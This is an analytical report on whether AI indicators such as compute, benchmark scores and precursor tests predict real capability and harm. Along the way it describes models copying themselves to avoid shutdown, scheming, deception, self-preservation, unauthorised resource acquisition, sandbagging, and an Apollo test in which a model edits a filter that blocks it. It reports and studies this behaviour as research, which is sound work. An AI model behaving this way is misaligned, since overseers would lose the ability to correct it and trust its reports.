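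Large-scale deaths score high because they would be very informative, but anyone choosing an early warning wants to act before they happen. Value of information doesn't measure the time left to respond, so an analyst has to consider that separately.

### How little the next few years may settle

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used the same kind of score in an earlier project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, to look for evidence that would bring two camps closer together. They recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued and searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

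The two groups barely persuaded each other. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons unrelated to the discussion, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Follow-up surveys showed that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

The question that would most reduce disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find dangerous abilities by 2030, such as a model's ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the worried group would worry less if it didn't. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each camp, the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

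Near-term questions about economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities weren't strong cruxes, though people often discuss these as signs of danger. The two sides mostly disagreed about what would happen later: how long AI would take to far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

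Near-term indicators can still be useful despite the 5% figure, which measures agreement between two groups chosen for their disagreement. An indicator can change one group's view substantially without bringing the groups together. For at least half the people in each group, some question was 5% to 10% as informative as learning the final answer. In one example from the report, a person starts with a forecast of 25%, which falls to 6.2% if a certain event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. They consider the event 20% likely. That is useful information for deciding on a safeguard, but a regulator may have to wait decades for an indicator that convinces everyone.

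One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would become more or less worried. This is nearly circular as an indicator. A change in worry would show that people had learned something important, but not what they had learned.

### Looking for early signs

Forecasters can only rate indicators that somebody has thought of. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find more. Researchers ask experts which *milestones*, or advances, would have to come before some important event. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to the ones it would help bring about. A milestone becomes a *canary*, or early warning sign, if many arrows lead out of it or if it lies on the only route to something important.

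In the election example, researchers would interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. Suppose the campaigners answer that voters stop talking to automated accounts once they notice that no human is replying. Language specialists would then map the advances needed for a more convincing conversation. The canary might be *sentiment analysis*, the ability to recognise emotion in text.

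The other illustration concerns AI that matches an average adult at the mental work needed for most jobs. It uses interviews with 25 experts about the limits of current methods. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves and chose three canaries, including flexible memory and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen.

If the map is right, the event can't occur without passing the bottleneck, so a bottleneck satisfies one of Dafoe's conditions: it will always be present when the event occurs. But it may also be present when the event doesn't occur, since a necessary advance may come decades earlier, or the event may never follow. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather accept too many canaries than miss one, which makes false alarms more likely. They also warn that a good map of what AI still lacks could help researchers advance AI faster.

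Observers need to be able to recognise a canary when it appears, which is hard with "flexible memory". People could disagree, for example, about whether a model with a large store of notes already has it. To use it as an indicator, researchers would first have to agree on a test, which again raises the problem of whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses *indications and warning*, a method from intelligence work. Analysts list the behaviour they would expect to see before a threat arrives, then watch for documented cases. The Institute calls the expected behaviour an indicator and a documented case an indication. Its seven indicators for people losing control of an AI system are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing goals that developers did not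 intend to train into the system, and gradual drift in behaviour.

A scale from 0 to 5 converts the cases into a warning level. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. Level 2 covers isolated cases in systems that people use, or several research findings about the same indicator. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 includes measurable harm, and at level 5 controls have failed. Because the top of the scale describes the event itself, only the lower levels can give early warning.

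The lower levels are also the easiest to reach by accident. A laboratory that runs more experiments on deception will probably find more of it, even if the models haven't changed. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that all seven indicators have already appeared, both in experiments and in deployed systems. This shows that the behaviour is real, but seeing an indicator again is weak evidence of a coming loss of control unless it has become more frequent or more serious.

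There is little evidence that either method gives useful warnings. Cremer and Whittlestone call theirs a prototype and say that the only way to learn how accurate it is is to try it and compare its predictions with what happens. The Institute's examples show that worrying behaviour occurs, but not how often it leads to something worse. Researchers could start measuring this before any catastrophe by counting the systems that show each behaviour and remain under control. Those cases are false alarms, and researchers need to count them to calculate a likelihood ratio.

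## Calculating how much predictive skill survives a chain

Most research on AI risk covers one link at a time. Some studies compare training compute with benchmark scores, and others compare benchmark scores with success at real work, but almost nobody can compare compute or benchmark scores with harm. Analysts therefore have to join the links themselves. Even if every link looks strong, the number at the start of the chain is usually not a fair guide to the harm at the end, and a few lines of algebra show why.

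### The product rule

The calculation uses three quantities recorded for the same large set of models: a benchmark score *X*, real-task ability *Y* and uplift *Z*. We rescale each one to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Rescaling doesn't change the correlations, but it makes the correlation between any two of the quantities equal to the average of their product.

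The calculation needs two assumptions. The *neighbour assumption* is that each quantity depends on earlier ones only through the quantity just before it. For someone who already knows a model's real-task ability, its benchmark score then reveals nothing more about its uplift. *Linearity* means that a one-point rise in one quantity changes the average of the next by the same amount everywhere on the scale. Under these assumptions,

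*Y* = *r*₁*X* + noise

*Z* = *r*₂*Y* + noise

where *r*₁ is the correlation between *X* and *Y*, *r*₂ is the correlation between *Y* and *Z*, and each noise term averages zero and is unrelated to anything earlier in the chain. To get the correlation between the two ends, multiply the second equation by *X* and take averages:

average of *XZ* = *r*₂ × (average of *XY*) + (average of *X* × noise) = *r*₂ × *r*₁ + 0

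Every further link multiplies the result by its own correlation, so for *n* links

end-to-end correlation = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

The geneticist Sewall Wright developed this way of tracing correlations through a diagram in the early twentieth century, and *Unifying Causal Models with Trek Rules* (2019) gives a modern proof. The skill of the best straight-line forecast is the square of the end-to-end correlation. The table shows the end-to-end correlation for chains of equal links, with the skill in brackets.

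| Links | Each link 0.9 | Each link 0.7 | Each link 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 (81%) | 0.70 (49%) | 0.50 (25%) |
| 2 | 0.81 (66%) | 0.49 (24%) | 0.25 (6.3%) |
| 3 | 0.73 (53%) | 0.34 (12%) | 0.13 (1.6%) |
| 4 | 0.66 (43%) | 0.24 (5.8%) | 0.06 (0.4%) |
| 5 | 0.59 (35%) | 0.17 (2.8%) | 0.03 (0.1%) |

Four links with a correlation of 0.7 each leave an overall correlation of 0.24 and a skill of 5.8%. The typical error shrinks by about 3%. In the earlier example, where success rates typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, a forecaster using the indicator at the far end of this chain would typically be off by 19.4 points.

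Analysts can easily undercount the links in a chain, and a diagram may show one arrow between a benchmark score and real behaviour where there are two or three. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found what they call a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. A benchmark's writers turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of scenarios, then turn the model's replies into a number. In 68% of the benchmarks, each scenario was a single isolated exchange with the model, which is not how people use these systems in serious work.

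### The ransomware chain with assumed links

The chain from training compute to ransomware losses has five links. To shorten the arithmetic, this example combines the last two, from uplift to attempts and from attempts to harm, into one. The correlations are assumed for illustration, not measured: 0.9 between compute and benchmark score, 0.8 between benchmark score and real-task ability, 0.5 between ability and uplift, and 0.3 between uplift and harm. Their product is 0.108.

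| Starting from | Correlation with harm | Skill | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.11 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Benchmark score | 0.12 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Real-task ability | 0.15 | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Uplift | 0.30 | 9.0% | 4.6% |

Compute predicts ransomware losses almost as well as a benchmark does, but both predict them poorly. Perfecting the two strongest links would raise the correlation for compute only from 0.11 to 0.15. Doubling the correlation at the weakest link, from 0.3 to 0.6, would quadruple the skill to 4.7%. A funder who wants better predictions should therefore probably pay for research on what attackers do with a capable model before paying for a better benchmark.

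The same compute figure correlates at 0.72 with real-task ability, a skill of 52%. Compute can therefore be a good proxy for what a model can do even when it is nearly useless for predicting how much damage follows.

### When the neighbour assumption fails

Developers with a lot of compute may also have more money for safeguards and more customers. Safeguards reduce the harm from a model of a given ability, and more customers probably increase it. Both effects connect compute to harm without passing through ability, so the neighbour assumption fails.

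An analyst who knows the other routes between two quantities can still calculate the correlation between them. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) considers a system in which one quantity affects another by two separate routes. The correlation between them is the sum of the products along each route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route from compute through ability to harm contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the route through safeguards contributes 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24. The correlation between compute and harm is then 0.06, one fifth of the 0.30 that an analyst who had studied only the ability route would have expected.

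Usually nobody knows all the routes. It is still possible to set limits by splitting *X* and *Z* each into a part that follows *Y* and a remainder that does not. This gives an exact equation:

*r*₁₃ = *r*₁₂*r*₂₃ + *q*√((1 − *r*₁₂²)(1 − *r*₂₃²))

Here *r*₁₃ is the correlation between the two ends and *q* is the correlation between the remainders. The product rule is the special case in which *q* is 0. Since *q* lies between −1 and 1, *r*₁₃ can differ from the product by at most the square-root term. If both links have a correlation of 0.7, the end-to-end correlation can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1.00. If both are at 0.9, it can be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.00. *When is correlation transitive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proves that both extremes are possible, so narrowing the range requires more information.

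Langford, Schwertman and Owens derived the condition for a guaranteed positive sign from these limits in 2001. As Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues (2009), in *The Transitivity Misconception of Pearson's Correlation Coefficient*, explain, two positive links guarantee a positive correlation between the ends only if

*r*₁₂² + *r*₂₃² > 1

If the two links are equally strong, each correlation must exceed 0.707 to meet the condition. Social scientists conventionally call a correlation of 0.5 large, so most of the links they find fall well short of 0.707. In the ransomware chain, the assumed links of 0.9 and 0.8 meet the condition, but those of 0.8 and 0.5 do not.

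The sign sometimes reverses in real data. Langford and colleagues give an example from baseball, which Good Morning America retells. Among New York Yankees batters, those who hit more triples tended to have more total hits, and those with more total hits tended to have more home runs, yet triples and home runs were negatively correlated. A plausible reason is that triples reward fast runners and home runs reward strong hitters. Castro Sotos and colleagues cite an example from films. Ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with length, and length had a correlation of 0.51 with year of release. The product rule predicts a correlation of 0.16 between rating and year, but the actual figure was −0.15. Solving the equation for *q* gives about −0.38, so newer films tended to have lower ratings than older ones after adjusting for length.

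For longer chains, a correlation can be treated as the cosine of an angle, so that a correlation of 1 is 0°, 0 is 90° and −1 is 180°. Cook (2019) points out in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* that the angle between the two ends can't exceed the sum of the angles of the links. A link of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, so four of them add up to more than 180° and the ends can have any correlation. The four assumed links in the ransomware chain also allow any correlation between the ends. *Correlation chains*, a statistician's blog post, gives an example that readers can check by hand, in which three links are exactly 0.5 and the correlation between the ends is −1. Five equal links guarantee a positive correlation between the ends only if each link exceeds 0.95.

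These guarantees matter most when the links come from separate studies, as they do in AI. If one team measures *X* and *Y* while another measures *Y* and *Z*, neither has the data to calculate *q*. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) examines how strong the links must be to guarantee a chosen end-to-end correlation. By the equation above, two equally strong links must each be 0.87 to guarantee at least 0.5.

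The extremes are worst cases, and an analyst who knows nothing about *q* has no reason to expect it to be positive or negative. *When is correlation transitive* makes this precise by treating all arrangements of the three quantities that fit the two known correlations as equally likely. The average end-to-end correlation is then exactly the product of those two correlations. This makes the product a good first estimate, though analysts often know something about *q*, such as that companies with very capable models also tend to work on safeguards.

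### When the relation is not a straight line

Linearity matters as much as the neighbour assumption. Jiang, Ding and Geng (2014), in *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs*, construct examples in which the neighbour assumption holds perfectly and both links are positive, yet the first and last variables are negatively related. To adapt one of these examples to AI, suppose that models have ability level 0, 1 or 2, and that the chance of harm is 10% at levels 0 and 1 but 90% at level 2. Every model that passes a benchmark is at level 1. Of those that fail, 60% are at level 0 and 40% are at level 2, perhaps because the most able models fail on purpose.

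The models that pass have a higher average ability than those that fail, 1.0 against 0.8, and higher ability never reduces the chance of harm. Yet the models that pass have a 10% chance of causing harm, against 42% for those that fail. The averages are misleading because almost all the danger is at level 2. Jiang and colleagues show that if harm instead rose by the same amount with each level, the group with the higher average ability would also have the higher chance of harm. Capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which safety frameworks require stronger safeguards, exist because people expect danger to rise sharply at some point, so analysts should not assume that it rises linearly.

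Experiments don't remove this problem. Even if they establish that a treatment improves a proxy and that the proxy improves the outcome, the treatment may still make the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a drug raises the chance of a regular heartbeat by 62 percentage points, and a regular heartbeat raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points. Multiplying the two effects predicts a gain of about 19 points, but the drug causes a loss of 5 points.

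This happens because there are two kinds of patients, and nobody can tell them apart. In 70% of patients, the drug almost always corrects the heartbeat, but nearly all of them would have done well anyway. The other 30% depend on a regular heartbeat. Nearly all of them have one without the drug, and the drug disrupts it in about a fifth of this group. The two effects would multiply exactly if patients did not differ in this hidden way and the drug acted only through the heartbeat.

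### Information that nobody can recover

A more general theorem, the *data processing inequality*, requires the neighbour assumption but not linearity. It concerns *information*, meaning how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In a chain where each quantity depends only on its neighbour, no quantity can carry more information about the target than any quantity between it and the target. For example, if compute affects harm only through ability, knowing compute can't reduce uncertainty about harm more than knowing ability does.

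The theorem also covers anything an analyst calculates from a measurement. Reweighting the questions in a benchmark, or feeding its results into a more sophisticated model, may make the information easier to use but can't add any. To add information, the analyst needs a new measurement, ideally one whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. The theorem implies that a chain can never be more informative than its least informative link. It doesn't determine how much information a particular chain loses, which could be none or almost all of it.

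Many safety decisions depend on a yes or no, so it is worth working through a chain of such answers. Suppose that an uplift trial wrongly judges whether a model is dangerous 10% of the time, a cheaper practical test disagrees with the trial 10% of the time, and a benchmark disagrees with the practical test 10% of the time. Assume that the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. The benchmark gives the wrong answer about danger if one error occurs or if all three do, because two errors cancel:

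3 × 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.1³ = 0.244

So the benchmark is wrong about 24% of the time. For *n* links that each err with probability *e*, the overall error rate is (1 − (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ) ÷ 2. With ten links that each err 10% of the time, the overall error rate is about 45%, little better than tossing a coin.

When a danger is rare, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 75.6% can more than halve the chance that a warning is correct. The likelihood ratio of a warning falls from 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 for the uplift trial to 0.756 ÷ 0.244 = 3.1 for the benchmark. If 5% of models are dangerous, a warning from the trial raises the chance of danger to 32%, while a warning from the benchmark raises it to only 14%.

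### Why a link can look stronger or weaker than it is

All these calculations assume that the analyst knows the strength of each link. Even an honest measurement can mislead in either direction.

Random error in measurement weakens a correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *X* × reliability of *Y*)

where *reliability* is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences. If benchmark scores have a reliability of 0.8, measurements of real-task success have one of 0.6, and the true correlation is 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.55. Analysts can reverse the formula to recover the true figure, but a forecaster should correct only for errors in measuring the target. The forecaster will have to work with noisy benchmark scores in practice, so removing their noise on paper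 exaggerates what the scores can predict. With the correction for the target alone, the link is about 0.72.

Noise in measuring a middle quantity weakens the measured correlations on both sides of it, so multiplying those correlations can understate how much predictive skill survives the chain. Suppose that ability has a true correlation of 0.8 with both its neighbours, but researchers can measure it only with a reliability of 0.64. Each link then appears to be 0.64, and the product is 0.41. The real correlation between the ends is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because measurement error doesn't change ability's true correlation with either neighbour.

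The range of cases matters as well. A study that includes everything from tiny models to the largest ones will usually find a strong link between compute and ability. Someone choosing among this year's leading models is comparing systems that all used a great deal of compute. If the spread of the proxy shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, while the line and the scatter around it stay the same, a correlation *r* becomes

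*ur* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

Halving the spread reduces a correlation from 0.7 to 0.44 and its predictive skill from 49% to 19%. The higher figures are right for sorting all models, and the lower ones for deciding which of the leading models needs a closer look. It would be a mistake to multiply one link's correlation across all models by another link's correlation among only the leading ones.

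Two measures can be correlated only because both follow a trend over time. Newer models generally use more compute and score higher on benchmarks, and many other things have also risen over the same years. Suppose a steady upward trend accounts for 80% of the variation in each of two measures, benchmark scores and ransomware losses, and nothing else connects them. Each then has a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with the date. By the product rule, even if no criminal had ever used a model, the scores and losses would have a correlation of 0.8 with each other.

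Comparing models released at about the same time, or comparing changes from one generation to the next, removes most of this effect. A forecaster may want to keep the trend because it may continue and help predict next year's losses, but the date alone would then predict them just as well as the benchmark. In this case, the fair baseline for measuring skill is a continuation of the trend, because the long-run average is too easy to beat.

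### What an extreme score implies

People pay most attention to a proxy when its value is extreme. Measure both the proxy and the target in standard deviations from their averages. The best straight-line prediction is then

predicted target = *r* × proxy

Across four links, each with a correlation of 0.7, *r* is 0.24, so a model that scores 3 standard deviations above average is predicted to be only 0.72 standard deviations above average on the target. With the correlation of 0.11 assumed for compute and ransomware, the prediction falls to 0.32. Statisticians call this *regression towards the mean*. It happens because extreme scores are partly due to factors unrelated to the target, such as training data that happened to suit the test.

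A forecaster who doesn't shrink the predictions this way has a skill of −52% after the same four links, and a typical error 23% larger than the baseline's.

The effect also applies in reverse, from true danger to proxy. A model whose true danger is 3 standard deviations above average will, on average, have a proxy value only 0.72 standard deviations above average. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a rule that flags proxy values more than 2 standard deviations above average will catch only about 9% of models that dangerous.

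Even so, a weak proxy can be worth acting on. Under the same bell curve, about 2.3% of all models have a target more than 2 standard deviations above average, compared with 9% of models whose proxy value is 3 standard deviations above average. Severe results are therefore about four times as likely among models with that extreme score, even though the chain's skill is only 5.8%. That is enough to justify a closer inspection if the harm would be very large and the inspection costs little. It would be a poor reason to cancel the model, since about nine in ten models with that score don't have a target in the extreme range. The calculation also depends on the bell curve and the straight line holding for extreme cases, where data are scarcest.

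### A low correlation is not a low probability

The risk models described earlier also multiply one number for each step of an attack, but those numbers are probabilities. Their product is the chance that every step succeeds, so a tiny result means that the event is rare. When the numbers are correlations, a tiny result means that the proxy is a poor predictor of the target. A small probability can still be known exactly, as with the 1 in 1,296 chance of rolling four sixes with four fair dice. The correlation of 0.11 in the ransomware example does not mean an 11% chance of an attack, and it would be the same whether attacks were common or rare.

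Yu and colleagues, for example, estimate what a medium-sized platform might owe each year because its model reproduces copyrighted text. They multiply the model's failure rate on a benchmark (0.6%) by the share of requests that are hostile and relevant (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a claim (about 0.2%), the number of requests a year (about 3.6 million) and the average damages (about $31,600). The result is roughly $14,000 a year, which they give only to the nearest power of ten.

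That estimate can be useful even if benchmark scores hardly predict which of two platforms will owe more. But the uncertainty in its factors accumulates. If each of the five factors could typically be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could typically be off by a factor of about 12. If all five errors were in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of 243.

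Analysts can confuse the two calculations. They may infer from a weak correlation that harm is unlikely, or from a precise-looking estimate of average losses that the benchmark behind it can identify the dangerous models.

### Chains that keep their skill

A long chain loses little predictive skill if its links are almost exact. Five links with correlations of 0.99 leave a correlation of 0.95 between the ends and a skill of 90%. Even without the neighbour assumption, the angles add up to about 41°, so the correlation between the ends must be at least 0.76. Links this strong are mostly bookkeeping, such as calculating the number of arithmetic operations from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. An analyst can add several such steps to the start of a chain and lose very little skill.

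Averages are also much easier to predict than single cases. Suppose the correlation between a proxy and harm is 0.24 for individual models, and we sort a very large number of models by the proxy and divide them into groups of 100 with similar values. If the other causes of harm are independent from model to model, they mostly cancel out within each group, and the correlation between the groups' average proxy and average harm is about 0.93. An insurer or regulator that sets one rule for a whole class of systems could make good use of such a proxy.

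This works only if the groups differ in the proxy. Groups put together at random would show the same weak correlation as individual models. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the models share, such as a benchmark flaw that inflates every high score. The most capable models, which cause the most concern, are too few to fill even one group of 100.

The best way to avoid the losses of a chain is to measure the proxy and the target in the same cases. The resulting correlation includes every route between the two, known or unknown, and replaces the product of the link correlations. Comparing it with that product can also reveal connections outside the chain. *When is correlation transitive* gives an example in which two links each have a correlation of 0.5, so the product rule predicts 0.25 between the ends, but the actual correlation is 0.4. This suggests that something else connects the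 ends, perhaps a common cause of all three quantities.

Direct measurement needs many cases, though, especially when the relation is weak. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation that exists, a study needs about 130 models if the correlation is 0.24, and about 670 if it is 0.11, the value assumed for compute and ransomware. Researchers would also need to know how much harm each of those models had caused.

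## Checking whether test scores predict what a system can do

The ransomware example assumed a correlation of 0.9 between training compute and benchmark scores, and 0.8 between benchmark scores and real-task ability. Researchers can measure all three quantities on the same models, so they can estimate both correlations instead of assuming them. Most of the studies are small, though, and a measure that predicts one test well may predict a very similar one poorly.

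### From compute to scores

More compute generally lowers a model's *loss*, a measure of prediction error closely related to perplexity. Loss falls so smoothly that developers can forecast a large model's loss from the results of small ones. Scores on a particular test are much harder to forecast. Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that only a minority of the formulas for forecasting these scores extrapolate reliably.

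In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for a better measure. They gave a model an expert's worked solution to a problem and recorded the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word, based on the text before it. A model that can't yet solve the problem alone may still give the right next step a high probability, so this measure can show progress while the test score is stuck near zero.

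They tried it on OLMo-3-7B, whose developer has published copies saved throughout training. They fitted curves to the scores of copies from the first 80,000 training steps, then used the curves to predict scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The table shows how far each prediction was from the final score, in percentage points, for four of the ten tests.

| Test | Compute | Loss | Expert solutions |
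|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10.5 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| ARC Easy | 3.6 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 7.1 | 13.1 | 2.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Average of all ten | 5.5 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are the easier and harder parts of one set of science questions, yet predictions based on loss were almost perfect for ARC Easy and off by 13 points for ARC Challenge. A good fit to the early data did not rule out such misses. On HellaSwag, every curve explained more than 90% of the variation in the early scores.

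The new measure more than halved the average error, but compute or loss predicted five of the ten test scores more accurately. Patel and colleagues call their measure comparable on those five. That overstates its accuracy on OpenBookQA, where its prediction was off by 7 points and the prediction from compute was almost exact. All ten results come from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

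Comparing different models is harder than following one. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 open models from six families on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They then measured how well other rankings of the models matched these, using a *rank correlation*, which compares only the order of the models. The correlation averaged 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text and 0.81 for a combination of measures based on expert solutions. If these behave like ordinary correlations, the skill is about 13% for loss and 66% for the combination. Compute improves a model largely by reducing loss, though the two are not the same. An assumed correlation of 0.9 between compute and scores therefore looks too high for a group of models like this one, which had also received different kinds of further training.

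The study also shows how much better a proxy can look when it is chosen with hindsight. Patel and colleagues had 80 versions of their measure to choose from. When they chose the best combination of three using all the test scores, it reached 0.88. When they chose a combination using four tests and a sample of the models, then applied it to the other two tests, the figure fell to 0.78. Even this is somewhat favourable, because the final ranking included the models they had used to make the choice.

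The method worked well for choosing training data. Patel and colleagues compared pairs of text collections, drawn from a set of 25, and used very small models to predict which of each pair would produce the better large model. They got more than 85% of the pairs right with about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Predicting equally well from small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute. To apply the method to a dangerous capability, somebody would first have to write expert solutions to the dangerous task, and that document would itself be a hazard.

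### Short tests that predict long ones

In the SWE-bench benchmark, a model receives real problem reports from open-source software projects and has to write code changes, called *patches*, that pass automated tests. Long tasks like these are expensive to create and run, so many people would like a cheap way to predict SWE-bench scores.

In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues suspected that success on long tasks depends on simpler abilities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They made small computer-generated tests of each. A simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests correlated above 0.8. One test of about ten steps correlated strongly with many tests that take hundreds.

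A correlation of 0.95 implies a skill of 90%, which would be remarkable for a test that takes so few resources. But the abstract omits the number of models tested, which greatly affects how precise the estimate is. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from 0.42 to almost 1 with 5 models, from 0.80 to 0.99 with 10, and from 0.88 to 0.98 with 20.

Trying several tests makes a lucky result more likely. With 5 models, a test that measures nothing relevant has about a 5% chance of a correlation above 0.8. Someone who tries ten such tests has a 40% chance of finding at least one correlation that high.

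Part of the correlation may also come from both scores rising over time. If the adaptability test and SWE-bench each had a correlation of 0.9 with a model's release date, the correlation between the two tests among models released at the same time would be 0.74, and the skill would be 54% instead of 90%. If each had a correlation of 0.95 with the date, those figures would be 0.49 and 24%. Brown and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. Their forecasts of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars, which made them more likely to be correct.

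Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, could run a stricter check because it had written its easy-to-run tests before the tests they were supposed to predict. The later tests measured *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against the aims of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo wrote tests of two abilities that scheming seems to require, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know. In one test, a filter blocks a word that the model has been told to write, and the model has to notice this and edit the filter. In December 2024, Apollo published the tests of scheming itself.

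*Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports Apollo Research's results from running both sets of tests on 22 models, with 100 runs of each test per model. Scores on the earlier tests were poor predictors of scores on the later ones. The easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. Many of the hard versions depended on one unexpected insight, so even very capable models scored zero. Apollo also looked for a score on the earlier tests that could serve as an alarm for scheming. The alarms that missed few scheming models were mostly trivial, because they counted a model as scheming only if it reached a score on the later tests that hardly any model reached.

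The earlier tests correlated at 0.82 with an index of general capability, while the scheming tests correlated at only 0.41, too weak to be statistically significant. If the two sets shared only general capability, the product rule would give a correlation of 0.34 between them and a skill of 11%. The earlier tests may therefore have measured mostly general capability. They lacked what Salaudeen and colleagues call *discriminant validity*, the ability to tell apart things that should be distinct.

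Apollo Research suspects that its scheming tests also measured a model's willingness to scheme, which a test of ability would not predict. It warns that the analysis is less rigorous than a published paper, and recommends testing a capability directly wherever possible.

### Whether working programmers would accept the result

Even a direct test of programming may overstate how much useful work a model can do. Automated tests check whether a patch behaves correctly in the cases their writers thought of. A software project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and whether it breaks something else.

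METR measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench problems. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. All but 31 patches, which were part of a side check, had passed the automated tests.

Maintainers disagree, so METR also gave them 47 patches written by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so 100% means its patches were accepted as often as the human ones. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have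 been accepted.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

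A forecaster could easily correct for a constant gap, but in METR's data the gap ranged from 18 points for one project to 43 for another. It may also be changing over time. The acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR looked only at models that had led the field on release, the difference was 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The data therefore show that automated scores were too high, but not whether the gap is growing.

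### The same patches, scored two ways

METR often summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. For the five models in the maintainer study, METR calculated the time horizon once judging success by the automated tests and once by the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Automated tests | Maintainers |
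|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

A rule requiring stronger safeguards above 30 minutes would apply to four of these models under the first standard and none under the second. The models' ranking also changes. GPT-5 is second by automated tests but tied for last by the maintainers' decisions, and the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.46.

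Five models are too few to draw strong conclusions from that correlation, and METR warns that the individual figures are unstable. Most tasks in the benchmark take people a similar length of time, so METR had to extend its curves beyond the data to estimate the task length at which some models would succeed half the time. METR considers only the overall difference in level to be robust. Even so, anyone who uses a time horizon as an indicator has to specify who or what decides that a task is complete.

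### Whether programmers work faster

A patch that a maintainer would accept may still save no time if a programmer has to spend an hour explaining the task and checking the answer. In an early 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so a forecaster relying on that score would probably have expected AI to speed the developers up.

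METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Benchmark scores and productivity therefore seem to have risen together, but neither result from the second trial is clearly different from zero.

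METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

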